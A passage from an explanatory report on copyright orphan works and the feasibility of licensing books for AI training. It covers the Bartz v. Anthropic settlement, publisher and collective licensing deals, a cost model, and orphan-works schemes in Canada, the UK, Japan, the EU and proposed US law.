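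The library had expected the 90-day notice to catch mistakes, and in a sense it did, since nobody had yet read a book online without permission. But a living novelist with a film credit should not have been on the list. The episode does not provide an error rate, because the Guild had every reason to pick the easiest cases and nobody published a search for all the rest. It does suggest that some "orphans" in library studies result from searches that stopped too early. It also showed that a motivated searcher with a short public list could, in an afternoon, find owners the library had missed.

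### The Bartz settlement

The largest recent search for book owners came out of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued the company that makes Claude over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. A judge ruled in 2025 that training models on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and the lawyers and a settlement administrator had to contact the owners to distribute the money.

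Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million copies of books, but the final list in the settlement contained 482,460 works. Many of the copies were duplicates, and many other books did not meet the definition of the class, the group of owners covered by the settlement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) required each book to have an ISBN or an ASIN, which is Amazon's own catalogue number. Its copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions meant that every owner in the class could seek statutory damages, and they gave the lawyers a way to match each file to a registration.

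The administrator collected addresses from the Authors Guild, the Authors Registry, a science fiction writers' association, more than 170 publishers, the main American ISBN agency, the Copyright Office, Amazon and web searches. It wrote to 594,945 possible owners and had nobody to write to for only 86 works. Notices reached 506,194 of the possible owners, but only in the sense that they were not returned as undeliverable. About 15% of the intended recipients were therefore unreachable. The delivered notices still covered 480,114 works, or 99.5%, because most books had more than one possible owner and one delivered notice per book was enough.

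By 16 April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%. The administrator estimated its expenses at about $15 million, or about $31 for each work on the list, and the court found the estimate reasonable. The cost per work is much less than the $100 that four hours of staff time would cost, but the two sums cover different things. The $15 million pays for advertising, handling claims and distributing money as well as finding addresses. It excludes the time lawyers spent building the list and the work of the publishers and societies that supplied contacts. The search also offered owners money, which no library can match, so they had much more reason to reply than they would to a stranger asking for a free licence.

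The administrator can deliver a notice without finding the owner, because the notice may go to an old email account or to a publisher that returned the rights decades ago. The court accepted a late request to leave the settlement from an author named Castells, who said that he had never received a notice. He had heard about the case from his aunt, who was also his co-author and had heard about it from a friend. The heirs of a dead author would have been less likely to hear about it than these two living authors, who were in touch with each other.

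The share of works claimed has a similar weakness. According to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a work counts as claimed if any one of its owners files, and an author who did nothing still gets a share if the publisher filed. A large publisher can claim thousands of titles from its own database, including those by authors it lost touch with years ago, and each of these claims raises the rate as much as one from a living author. The rate rose from about 54% in the lawyers' March filing to 91.3% in April. The Guild links the late rise to its campaign to remind authors, but bulk claims by publishers could also have caused it, and the published totals do not separate the two.

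A further objection is that nobody systematically examined who owned the books. US law presumes that the facts in a registration certificate are correct if the owner registered within five years of publication, and the court relied on that presumption when it certified the class. Outside educational publishing, an author and publisher could accept an equal split by default instead of dividing the money according to their contract. A court-appointed official gets involved only if two claimants disagree. If a publisher claims a novel whose rights went back to the author in 1995, and nobody can trace the author, there may be no one to contest the claim. The settlement can still work well, because its purpose is to pay claims over past copying. But a developer who wants a licence needs to know who can grant it, and that may not be the person who was paid.

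Some owners of the 41,970 unclaimed works will have read the notice and ignored it, and others left the settlement to sue for themselves, so this figure is not a count of orphans either.

### Rare orphans or a narrow list

These results could mean that libraries have exaggerated the problem. Across almost half a million books, the administrator failed to deliver a notice for only 2,346. Library searchers had less money and time, offered owners little or nothing, and sometimes treated a lack of reply as evidence that the owner could not be found. In Stratton's study, 21 of the 43 orphans were counted as such only after letters and calls had produced no result. An offer of $3,000 might have prompted some of their owners to reply. Michigan's list also supports this reading.

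The Bartz list left out most of the books that are likely to be orphans. Of Stratton's 43 orphans, 35 were published before 1970 and had no ISBN, so even if perfectly registered, they could not have been on the list without a later edition or an Amazon listing. *Canal Towns of Ohio* was registered and renewed, but it could not have been on the list either. The registration rule also excluded a large group of unregistered books. Their owners, such as a parish historian who had 200 copies printed, are harder to find because they never filed a registration form with a name and address. The books in the pirate libraries had already been through some selection, because somebody had to think each one worth copying and uploading.

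Some of the excluded books are not orphans, because their owners are easy to find. Several established Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, objected because the settlement did not cover their titles. The court replied that owners of unlisted books keep their right to sue. The millions of downloads left off the list thus include books with obvious owners, books with missing owners and many duplicates, and the settlement provides no way to tell how many there are of each.

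The settlement and the library studies give consistent results for the books they both cover. Stratton found no orphans among her ten books from the 2000s, all from commercial publishers or institutions, and Carnegie Mellon had little trouble finding the publishers of books from the 1980s and 1990s. One would expect a very high delivery rate for registered books with ISBNs from those results. A developer can therefore expect to reach somebody about nearly every registered trade book of recent decades, although that person may not hold the right to license it for training. The library samples are a better guide for a monograph from 1962, and the Carnegie Mellon team could not find the publishers of more than a third of its books from the 1950s and 1960s.

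## Licensing books in bulk when many owners are unknown

A developer who finds a book's owner must still agree with them on a price, the length of the licence and the permitted uses. Negotiating separately over 100,000 books would take far too long, so developers look for sellers who can license many books at once. At present these sellers are publishers, online platforms that sign up authors, and collecting societies.

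### What a developer can buy today

In November 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the big trade publishers to license books for AI training, according to The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI*. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) reports that the buyer pays $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. The deal covers selected nonfiction from the backlist (books from earlier years), and only if the author opts in. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg, citing an anonymous source, identified it as Microsoft. According to Fortune (2024), HarperCollins said the agreement has "clear guardrails around model output".

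The need for author consent limits which books such a deal can cover. If HarperCollins has lost touch with an author, or with a dead author's heirs, nobody can opt in. The book is then left out, even though its publisher is easy to find and willing to license it.

Several academic publishers have announced deals too. The Authors Guild (2025) lists Wiley, Taylor & Francis, Sage, De Gruyter Brill and the Oxford and Cambridge university presses in its comments to the White House science office. It cites a news report that Taylor & Francis expected to earn £58 million from AI in 2024. Taylor & Francis publishes journals as well as books, so this total does not give a price per book.

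Authors who control their own rights can license their books to AI companies through a platform. The best known is Created by Humans, which works with the Authors Guild. Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025) reports that the company verifies each author's identity and lets them offer all, some or none of their books. AI companies can buy the right to train on a book, or to have a model retrieve text from it when answering a question. The contract is non-exclusive, so authors can also sell elsewhere. They receive 80% of the proceeds, according to Friedman's *Created by Humans Officially Launches*, and can refuse any deal. In Poets & Writers' *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off*, co-founder Trip Adler said he expected payments of hundreds to thousands of dollars per deal, in proportion to a book's sales. The author of a forgotten monograph therefore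 has little reason to sign up, and heirs who don't know they own a copyright won't do so.

Collecting societies could reach more owners, because one society can represent thousands of small publishers and authors. In the UK, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) is working with the societies that represent publishers and authors to develop a licence for training and fine-tuning AI models and for looking up text. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) describes it as an opportunity for rightsholders who cannot negotiate their own deals. The CLA first planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but the publishers' society did not start inviting publishers to opt in until March 2026. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* reports that AI companies will pay a fee for the licence and get the text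 from an online store. The UK government is also piloting a marketplace for digital content, which was due to open at the end of January 2026, according to Hersey's *UK to launch AI copyright license market as minister says no progress* (2026).

In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center added AI rights to its annual licence for companies in mid-2024. The licence covers millions of works, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), but only for a subscriber's internal use. A company could let its staff run licensed articles through an AI system but could not rely on it to train a model for the public.

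All these arrangements are voluntary, so they cover only books whose owners, or someone acting for them, have agreed to take part. An orphan work can be included only by mistake, for example if a publisher offers a book whose rights it returned decades ago.

### Books that nobody sells

Publishers are most likely to license books that they still sell, because they have the contracts at hand and usually pay the authors royalties. Many twentieth-century books are no longer on sale. Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, took a random sample of 2,266 fiction titles sold new by Amazon itself, according to Copyright Evidence's *Heald (2014a)*. Reason's *Disappearing Books* reports that more than three times as many of the books on sale were first published in the 1850s as in the 1950s. Publishers issued far more books in the 1950s, so the difference in the share of each decade's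 books still on sale must be even larger.

Heald blames copyright, since anyone can reprint a novel from the 1850s but only the rightsholder can reprint one from the 1950s. The Illusion of More's *Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright* replies that he does not separate this effect from ordinary lack of demand. It also points to an unexplained dip for books from the 1980s, which were in copyright like those from the surrounding decades. In a follow-up study, Heald compared Amazon's stock with that of the largest used-book website. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, considers the gap between them good evidence that people still want some of the missing books.

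Many mid-century books have no current seller for a developer to approach, whatever the reason. Tarkowski and colleagues, citing Heald, write that few books still in copyright can be bought new. But Heald counted books on sale, and a large publisher can still own a book it no longer sells. He later found that US laws returning rights to authors significantly increased the number of books in print in some important classes, according to STIAS, a South African research institute. Some of the missing books therefore had authors who were ready to publish them once they regained the rights. His figures are a count of the books a developer would have to ask about individually, which outnumber the orphans.

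### What a larger budget can buy

A simple model shows which books a developer could license by paying more. Suppose it wants N in-copyright books and spends s on searching for each owner. It finds the owner with probability p, and an owner it finds agrees with probability r, for a fee of f. Then:

Total cost = N·s + N·p·r·f

Share of books licensed = p·r

The developer pays for every search, including the failures, but pays a fee only for the books it licenses. Each licensed book therefore costs s/(p·r) + f.

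The figures below are illustrative. The $5,000 fee comes from the HarperCollins deal, and the $100 search cost is based on the staff time in the British Library study.

| | Older books | Older books, double the fee | Recent books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books wanted (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Search cost per book (s) | $100 | $100 | $10 |
| Chance of finding the owner (p) | 60% | 60% | 95% |
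| Chance of agreement (r) | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Fee per book (f) | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Books licensed | 24,000 | 36,000 | 57,000 |
| Total cost | $130 million | $370 million | $286 million |
| Books with no owner to ask | 40,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 |

The 24% success rate in the "Older books" column is close to what Carnegie Mellon's library achieved with its random sample. This is only a rough check, because the library was asking for free permission to put books online. The agreement rates are guesses, because HarperCollins has not said how many authors opted in.

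Doubling the fee for older books brings in another 12,000 titles. The developer must also pay the higher fee for the 24,000 it could have licensed at the original fee, so each extra book costs $20,000. Even a fee high enough to persuade every known owner would secure only 60,000 books, because the other 40,000 have no known owner.

The model treats p as fixed, but a developer can raise it by spending money. The developer could spend more on each search, for example by reading probate files. A well-publicised offer also brings some owners forward, as the Bartz settlement presumably did. Both methods find the owners who are easiest to reach first, so each further increase in p is likely to cost more. If an owner still cannot be found, the developer cannot license the book at any fee.

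At a fee of $5,000 a book, searches account for only $10 million of the $130 million cost of licensing the older books. If the fee were $50, the 24,000 licences would cost $1.2 million in fees and $10 million in searches, or about $467 a book. Search costs therefore matter more to whether a licence is worth pursuing when a book is worth less to the developer. A deal with a large publisher avoids much of this expense, because one negotiation covers thousands of titles and the publisher contacts the authors.

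A developer that wants to train new models on the same books after the three-year term ends would also have to pay again. By then, it may have lost touch with some of the owners it found.

### Publishers that cannot promise the rights

A licence protects a developer only if the seller holds the right it is selling. A careful buyer therefore asks the seller to warrant in the contract that it has the rights, and often to pay compensation if that proves false. Many publishers cannot safely give this warranty for old books. Writers keep their rights unless they sign them away, as Alabama Public Radio's *Major authors hope new AI licensing site will help them keep control* (2025) points out, and no contract from 1962 mentions AI training. Most agents and publishers have now added terms about AI to their contracts, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trip Adler Looks to Build a Bridge Between Creators,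 AI Companies*. This helps with new books, but an old contract can be amended only if somebody can find the author.

HarperCollins dealt with this by adding addenda to its existing contracts, which is mostly paperwork for recent authors. If a larger publisher still held Harriet Brandvold's "book form" contract for *Canal Towns of Ohio*, it could offer the developer whatever rights it had, without promising that they included training. The developer would be paying for a licence that might be worthless, and would still risk a claim from the heirs. To be safe, it would also have to trace an heir and get their signature.

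When a book needs consent from both the publisher and the author, p is the chance of finding both. If the developer can find the publisher of 95% of its books and the author of 80%, and the two chances are independent, it will find both for 76%. The real figure may be somewhat higher, since publishers that are easy to find have often kept their authors' addresses.

The platforms have a similar weakness. An identity check confirms who a user is, but not that she owns the copyright. An author whose publisher returned her rights in a letter she has since lost may correctly believe that she can license the book but be unable to prove it to a buyer.

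### Whether licensing at scale is feasible

The Authors Guild says it is "simply false that licensing is too hard". It says licences for the books developers need are readily available, but understands that the big AI companies have recently turned most of them down. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents copyright owners, describes the licensing market as "robust and growing" and keeps a public list of deals, last updated in October 2026. Neither group says developers must license everything. The Alliance accepts in *Generative AI Licensing Isn’t Just Possible, It’s Essential* that licensing every work scraped from the internet may not be practical, and says owners are not asking for this.

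Matthew Stratton (2025), a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, makes the most detailed case that licensing is feasible, in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*. (He did not write the British Library study.) He notes that a licence from one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles and that the association has only about 110 members, so a developer could license a large collection through a manageable number of contracts. It would not matter if some owners refused, since Meta itself has argued that training data is "highly substitutable" and that a model works as well with or without any particular work.

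Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same premise. Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that one work adds almost nothing to a dataset of trillions of tokens, so negotiating over a single work is seldom worth anyone's time. Developers will therefore deal only with companies that control large collections, but these companies are few and do not own enough text. At its present rate, the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its 2024 model, Llama 3. Sag repeated in a proposed court brief in October 2026 that licensing at internet scale "is impossible".

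Sag also doubts that a collecting society could solve the problem. The American music society ASCAP can divide its income because it knows which songs people play, and it pays nothing to members who have earned less than it would cost to pay them. Nobody can reliably trace how much each book contributes to a model's answers, so he expects that a society for AI training would have to split its income equally among an enormous number of claimants, most of whom would be owed too little to be worth paying. This objection is stronger for social media posts than for books. HarperCollins and its buyer agreed on a flat fee per title without tracing each book's contribution, and a society for books could do the same.

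Tarkowski and colleagues make the narrower claim that there may be no way to license most in-copyright books, even with a great deal of money, because most have no owner who actively manages the rights. In comments quoted by The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024), Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub went further, saying that licensing enough data was not feasible even when developers knew who the owners were.

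Publishers and AI companies both have a stake in whether books can be licensed in bulk, because US courts may count lost licence fees against a developer that claims fair use. The present market is hard to interpret. Copyhype, a copyright law blog, argues that it is small because AI companies took the books they wanted without paying. If so, the small number of deals is weak evidence that deals are impossible. A few dozen deals with large companies also don't show that a developer could get a licence from everyone else.

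#### Recent books

For recent trade and academic books, the Guild and Matthew Stratton have the better case. The Bartz administrator delivered notices for nearly all the listed works, most of the large publishers are still in business, and several have already sold licences. Sag's figures are not an argument against licensing for a developer who only wants books. At the average length of the Harvard volumes, 15 trillion tokens would require about 61 million of the 100 million or more books ever published. No licensing programme will supply that many, but a developer can get web text elsewhere and still license a few hundred thousand good modern books.

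Price and consent are the main obstacles. At $5,000 a title, licensing a million books for three years would cost $5 billion. The largest companies could pay this, but a start-up or a university could not. The Copyright Alliance says, however, that nobody would expect a small company to pay what a giant does. The figure of 100,000 titles per publisher is a maximum, reached only if the publisher offers its whole list and every author whose consent it needs agrees. The HarperCollins deal covered only selected nonfiction, and Poets & Writers reported an outpouring of criticism from authors, many of whom thought the fee too low.

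Smaller publishers and self-published authors are harder to include. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many owners cannot yet reach the market. Most of these owners could be found, so their books are not orphan works, and a collective licence might include them fairly cheaply.

#### Older books

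Sag and Tarkowski and colleagues are closer to the truth about mid-century books. Many of the publishers have closed, the contracts do not mention digital uses, and the authors are often dead. The Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers once made a similar point when they defended the Google Books settlement, a failed plan to license millions of scanned books. They argued that most out-of-print works were not truly orphans, but also that finding owners and clearing rights cost too much, partly because someone had to work out whether the author or the publisher held the rights. This is consistent with the Guild's recent comments about readily available licences, which concern professionally written books that AI companies want now. Neither position implies that a developer could easily license a library's books from the 1950s.

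Even so, "no way to license" is too strong for out-of-print books as a whole. Publishers let Carnegie Mellon's Million Book Project include tens of thousands of out-of-print titles for free. A developer offering money might get permission for more, at least where the publishers still held the necessary rights. A developer should exclude the many mid-century American books that are in the public domain before estimating the cost of licensing the rest.

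The books that remain unlicensed will not be a random selection, because many will be self-published or from small presses, like the orphans in the British Library study. Matthew Stratton's point about substitutes works well for one recent biography among thousands, but less well when a collection loses most of its parish histories, club reports and small technical manuals, because the books that could replace them are often missing for the same reason.

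## Schemes that allow use after a failed search

Several countries have laws that allow the use of books whose copyright owners cannot be found, all of which require the user to search for the owner first. In Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan, a user whose search fails can buy a licence from a public body acting in the owner's place. The European Union instead lets libraries and similar institutions use the work without a licence once they have recorded a failed search. The United States has neither arrangement, although Congress has considered bills that would also require a search first.

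### Licences from a public body

Since 1989, Canada's Copyright Board, a tribunal that also sets royalty rates, has licensed the use of works whose owners cannot be found. Anyone may apply. According to slides from the Copyright Board of Canada (2025), the work must be published, and the applicant must satisfy the Board that they made reasonable efforts to find the owner and failed. The Board's *General Information* advises applicants to begin with a web search and then ask the relevant collecting society, publishers, libraries and archives.

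The Copyright Board of Canada sets the price and conditions of each licence. According to a 2010 study for the Board, it can license use only in Canada and cannot waive the author's moral rights, such as the right to be named. The collecting society Access Copyright recommends terms, holds the royalties and keeps looking for the owner, according to its *Unlocatable Copyright Owners*. Copibec, a collecting society in Quebec, traced the author of a children's book through research and word of mouth. Under Canada's Copyright Act, an owner who returns can collect the royalties until five years after the licence expires.

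The United Kingdom opened its scheme on 29 October 2014. The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), a government agency, runs it, and any person or company may apply to use any type of work, published or not. The IPO's *Orphan works licensing scheme overview for applicants* sets out the procedure. The applicant first makes a diligent search and writes a report for each missing owner. A printed book can need one report for the author and another for the publisher. An online application can cover up to 30 works and costs from £20 for one work to £80 for 30. The IPO checks the search and the proposed use, and aims to decide within ten working days. If it approves the application, the applicant pays a licence fee, which is 10 pence per work plus tax for non-commercial use. For commercial use, the IPO bases the fee on what owners of similar works charge.

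Under the scheme's 2014 regulations, published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, a licence lasts at most seven years, covers only the UK and does not allow sub-licences. To renew it, the licensee needs evidence of a valid search. An owner who comes forward within eight years of the grant receives the licence fee, but the use can continue until the licence or its notice period ends. The IPO can also license a work that may already be out of copyright. This helps when nobody can establish when the author died, as with 22 of the orphan works in Barbara Stratton's British Library study.

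Japan already licensed works whose owners could not be traced, and in 2023 it passed a law to add a simpler procedure. The new procedure, outlined on the government website Japanese Law Translation, applies to published works that nobody manages, if public information does not give users an efficient way to learn what the owner wants. The user takes steps to ask the owner and, if these fail, applies to the Commissioner for Cultural Affairs and deposits compensation. The user may then use the work for the term stated in the licence. If the owner objects later, the Commissioner may revoke the licence, and the owner can collect the compensation.

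This procedure depends on whether the user can learn the owner's wishes, so a user who finds the owner but gets no reply might also obtain a licence, even though the book is not an orphan work. APAA (2025), an association of Asian patent attorneys, notes that works registered with a Japanese collecting society do not qualify. Digital Policy Alert's *Japan* reports that the government proposed a fee of 13,800 yen per application. The same tracker's *Amendment to Copyright Act enters into force* gives 26 May 2026 as the start date, so it is too early to judge uptake.

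### The EU's exception for libraries

The European Union's *Directive 2012/28/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) created an exception to copyright for publicly accessible libraries, museums and educational establishments, as well as archives and public broadcasters. These institutions may use books and other writings in their collections that first appeared in an EU country, and some films and recordings. Photographs qualify only if they are part of another work, such as a book.

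Before using a book, the institution must search in good faith for its owners and those of any pictures or other works inside it. It normally searches in the country of first publication, using that country's list of sources. The European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022) found that the lists ranged from 25 sources in Finland to 229 in Germany, across all types of work. The institution sends its results to a national authority, which forwards them to a public EU database.

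Under the EU scheme, an institution whose search for a book's owner has failed can put the book online without paying a fee. It may also copy the book for digitisation, indexing, cataloguing, preservation or restoration. Any such use must serve the institution's public-interest mission, and it may earn only enough to cover the costs of digitising the work and making it available. The permission has no fixed end date and applies throughout the EU. An owner can end a work's orphan status at any time and is then due fair compensation for past use, at a level that each country decides. If the institution finds some of the owners but not others, it needs permission from those it has found.

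### *Spare Rib*

British institutions used the exception more than anyone else, mainly because of one magazine. *Spare Rib* was a feminist monthly that ran from 1972 to 1993 and had 4,558 contributors, many of whom are now untraceable. The British Library scanned all 239 issues and put them online in 2015. *Orphan Works, Mass-Digitisation of Cultural Heritage, and Licensing Barriers* (Korn, Kheria and Terras, 2026) reports that the archive contained about 11,400 orphan works, an average of 48 per issue and some 57% of its content. In June 2016 the Library removed about 20% of the content, and its curator asked contributors to come forward and give permission for their work to be restored (Russell, 2016, *Update on the digital Spare Rib*).

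The UK repealed the exception when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, and the Library took the archive down. Reisz's *Going spare* had reported that a smaller site with essays and selected pages would stay online. An IPO spokesperson told Korn and colleagues that the UK had been unable to replicate the cross-border arrangements in its trade agreements. That explains the loss of access in the EU, but the UK could have kept an exception for readers at home. RLUK's *Concern as post-Brexit copyright rules restrict access to materials* (2021) reports that librarians had raised the problem with the government for a couple of years, to no apparent effect.

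The IPO advised institutions to apply for licences instead and to limit access to users in the UK. For *Spare Rib*, this would have meant 380 applications at £80 each, or £30,400, plus £1,140 in licence fees before tax. The total would have been fairly modest, at less than £3 a work, but would have bought at most seven years of access. The Library would also have had to submit a search report for every missing owner. Under its January 2021 guidance, the IPO accepts an existing search only if somebody has already used it in a successful licence application.

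### Uptake

None of these schemes has had many users. The first Canadian figure below comes from Excess Copyright (2014), a blog critical of the Board, and the EU figures come from the European Commission. Korn and colleagues collected the other figures.

| Scheme | Period or date | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1989–2014 | 277 licences |
| Canada | 2020–2025 | 40 licences |
| Hungary | 2009–2014 | 39 licences |
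| Japan, older procedure | 1999–2010 | 20 licences |
| United Kingdom | October 2014–December 2024 | 1,832 works on the register |
| EU database | June 2020 | 18,649 works |
| EU database | October 2022 | 7,597 works |

The rows are not strictly comparable because a licence can cover several works and the UK register includes withdrawn applications. All the figures are tiny compared with the 91 million or so orphan works of all kinds that the IPO estimates British cultural institutions hold. The EU total fell after Brexit because British institutions had contributed 61% of the entries.

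The UK government (2014) expected users to pay £59,700 a year in administration fees, but they paid £1,492 in the scheme's first year, according to a review by the Intellectual Property Office (IPO). The 48 applications that year covered 294 works, of which 229 were still images and only 47 were written works. The IPO licensed 35 works for commercial use at an average of £228 each, and 212 for non-commercial use for £21.20 in total. Libraries and museums were still not regular users in the year to August 2020, when they made 12 of the 40 applications, according to the IPO's *Orphan works licensing scheme* (2020).

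Officials have rarely refused applications, so strictness is not the reason. The UK's Intellectual Property Office had refused none of the 222 applications it received by August 2020, according to its *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020). In Canada, the Copyright Board had turned down only eight requests by 2014, either because the applicant did not need a licence or because the work was unpublished.

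European institutions mostly blame the search. They told the Commission that some of the sources they had to consult were inaccessible or irrelevant. The risk of having to pay compensation also put them off, even though owners rarely reappeared. Much of this evidence comes from a survey in McGuinn, Sproģe and colleagues' *Study on the application of the Orphan Works Directive* (2021). Europeana's *Discover the review of the Orphan Works Directive* reports that 87 people or organisations took part, and that only 24% of the cultural institutions among them thought the directive had led to significant improvements. The survey was small, but the number of works in the database supports its findings.

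The Commission accepted that institutions had "rarely" used the directive but decided against amending it, partly because newer EU rules on out-of-commerce works might cover many of the same books. A post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, *The Orphan Works Directive is broken but the Commission won't fix it*, criticises that decision.

Korn and colleagues think that licensing schemes are "entirely unsuitable" for mass digitisation, because users must pay for every item and the licences expire and apply only in the country that issues them. They cite a study of the Scottish poet Edwin Morgan's scrapbooks, which contain about 54,000 items. One person would need nearly 15 years to search for the owners to the IPO's standard. They would prefer an exception like the one the UK lost. But an exception that requires the same search would remove the fees and keep the largest cost, the search itself,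 which European institutions complained about most.

Israel's 2019 law, which Korn and colleagues suggest as a model, is meant to reduce the cost of searching by varying the required search with the work's age and subject. It limits liability for non-commercial use. It also allows commercial use if the user first advertises its plans, but the user must pay a licence fee if the owner appears.

#### The case for a search per work

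The UK scheme grew out of a 2011 government review that recommended licensing individual orphan works, and it was never intended for mass digitisation. It seems to handle individual works reasonably well. In the first year, licensees republished old novels as e-books and used orphan works in television programmes, and one licence covered a poem for the centenary of the Gallipoli landings. A person who wants one old photograph for a family history can reasonably spend an afternoon searching for the copyright holder and £20 on an application.

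The number of licences also understates what the searches achieve. The IPO knows of cases where people found the owner by following its search guidance and so didn't need a licence. Applicants withdrew 16 of the first 48 applications, and the IPO lists finding the owner among the possible reasons.

Owners get protections they lacked when Michigan's library drew up its own list of supposed orphans. In the UK, an official checks each search, a public register lists the works people have asked to use, and the fee is set aside for the owner. The European Commission says the search required by the directive is a burden, but that an institution does it once and can then use the work without clearing the rights again.

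Few owners have come forward to claim their works. By August 2020, people had made 20 claims to works on the UK register, and the IPO had paid none of them. In the EU survey, 34 of the 40 respondents who answered the question said owners never or rarely ended a work's orphan status. Some respondents took this as proof that diligent searches correctly identify orphans. Others thought owners rarely knew anyone was using their work. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since an heir who does not know she owns a copyright has no reason to check a register.

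### A request to train a model

A company that wants to train a commercial model on a large collection of in-copyright books could, in principle, use the UK scheme to license those whose copyright owners it cannot find. The regulations do not mention training, but they let the Intellectual Property Office license any act that copyright restricts, including reproduction, and they do not exclude commercial applicants.

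The IPO could still refuse a licence. Under its guidance, it will not license inappropriate uses, which are likely to include any that people might see as offensive, in poor taste or contentious. Training commercial models on books without their authors' consent is contentious. If the IPO did agree, it would have to consider what developers pay for similar books when setting the fee. HarperCollins's $5,000 for three years is an obvious comparison, although a parish history might warrant a much lower fee.

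The standard terms suit a reprint or a website better than a model. The licensee must credit the author and give the licence number whenever it reproduces the work, and must stop using the material when the licence ends. The company could delete its scans after seven years, but the terms do not make clear whether it could keep a model trained on them. It could not sub-license the books to other developers. It would also have to scan the books and train the model in the UK, and if the model contained memorised passages, the licence would not cover copies of them in other countries.

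At Stratton's four hours a book, searching for the owners of all 100,000 books would cost about $10 million in staff time. Korn and colleagues estimate a similar search time of up to half a day per item. If 40% of the books were orphans, the searches would cost $250 per orphan. The company would then need 1,334 applications, costing about £107,000. The licences would cost another £9.1 million at the first-year average of £228 a work, but that average comes from only 35 works and may be a poor guide to the price of a training licence. The IPO would have to process almost 22 times as many works as it added to its register in ten years.

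A university doing non-commercial research might pay only 10 pence a book for a licence, if the IPO accepted training as a non-commercial use, but its search costs would be no lower. It might not need the licence, because UK law has an exception for text and data mining in non-commercial research.

The company could not use the EU directive, because only the listed types of institution qualify. It could not avoid this restriction by paying a library to scan the books. Under the directive's preamble, commercial partners may help fund digitisation, but such agreements should not give them any rights to use the orphan works. In 2022 the Commission considered adding private companies, such as publishers, but concluded that this would depart from the directive's purpose of helping organisations that act in the public interest.

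A national library or a university does qualify, but training a model is not among the purposes for which the directive allows it to copy books. The library could perhaps argue that a model built to catalogue its own collection falls under indexing or cataloguing, but this would be hard to argue for a general-purpose chatbot. The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on the directive by the time of the Commission's report, so the limits of these terms are untested. The library could put the scanned books online, but a developer who copied them from its website would need a separate legal basis, such as the EU's text and data mining exceptions.

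Neither design would help an American developer much if it wanted to use *Canal Towns of Ohio*. The book was first published in Cleveland, so the EU directive does not cover it. If a search failed to find Harriet Brandvold's heirs, the British or Canadian authorities could license the book for use in their own countries. The developer would still need permission or a defence under US law for every copy it made in the United States.

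## The attempts to pass an orphan works law in the United States

The American proposals would have let people use a work if they had searched for its owner and failed. If the owner later sued, the court could usually award no more than a reasonable licence fee. This is called a limitation on remedies, because the use would still infringe copyright but the owner could recover less. Unlike the schemes abroad, the proposals required neither official approval for each use nor payment in advance. The Senate passed a bill of this kind in 2008, but the House of Representatives never voted on it, and no later Congress has come as close to passing one.

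### From the 2005 inquiry to the Senate vote

The Copyright Office opened its inquiry in January 2005 at the request of Senators Orrin Hatch and Patrick Leahy. It received more than 850 written comments and held three days of public discussions in Washington and Berkeley. Jule Sigall, the official who presented the results to Congress in *The Copyright Office's Report on Orphan Works* (2006), said that the most substantive comments favoured limiting the remedies for infringement. A few people wanted to put all orphan works in the public domain, and others suggested a low fixed fee, such as $100 a work.

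The Copyright Office published its recommendation in January 2006. A user would have to make a "reasonably diligent" search before using a work, and credit the author and owner where possible. If the owner appeared, the user would owe reasonable compensation, roughly the fee the two would have agreed on before the use. A noncommercial user who stopped promptly would owe nothing. The Office declined to include works whose owners ignore requests for permission, because it thought the right to refuse permission includes the right not to answer.

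Some commenters wanted users to pay into a fund before using a work, much as licensees do in Canada and Britain. The Office thought this wasteful, since in most cases no owner would claim the money. It also decided against a public register of intended uses, although later drafts revived the idea.

Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for users' rights, objected that nobody could tell the market value of a work that had been out of circulation for decades. It wanted compensation capped at perhaps $200 a use. Museums had a similar worry, because they hoped to use hundreds or thousands of works at a time. Sigall answered that reasonable compensation could be zero if comparable licences were free.

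Lamar Smith, who chaired the House subcommittee on copyright, introduced the *Orphan Works Act of 2006* in May of that year. The bill closely followed the Copyright Office's plan and required the copyright owner to prove what a licence would have cost. The subcommittee approved the bill, but it went no further.

In 2008 both chambers tried again. Howard Berman introduced the House bill, the *Orphan Works Act of 2008*, on 24 April, and the subcommittee approved it on 7 May. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved its own version on 15 May, according to American Libraries' *Orphan Works Bills Move through Congress*. The full Senate passed that version, the *Shawn Bentley Orphan Works Act of 2008*, by unanimous consent on 26 September. Publishers praised the vote, according to Authorlink's *Publishers Applaud Senate Passage of 'Orphan Works' Law* (2008). The House bill never left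 the full Judiciary Committee, and Congress adjourned without passing either bill.

### How the drafts differed

The U.S. Copyright Office returned to the subject in 2015 with a draft law of its own, which it modelled on the Senate bill. All three of the later texts share the 2006 mechanism, but they differ on several points that matter to users:

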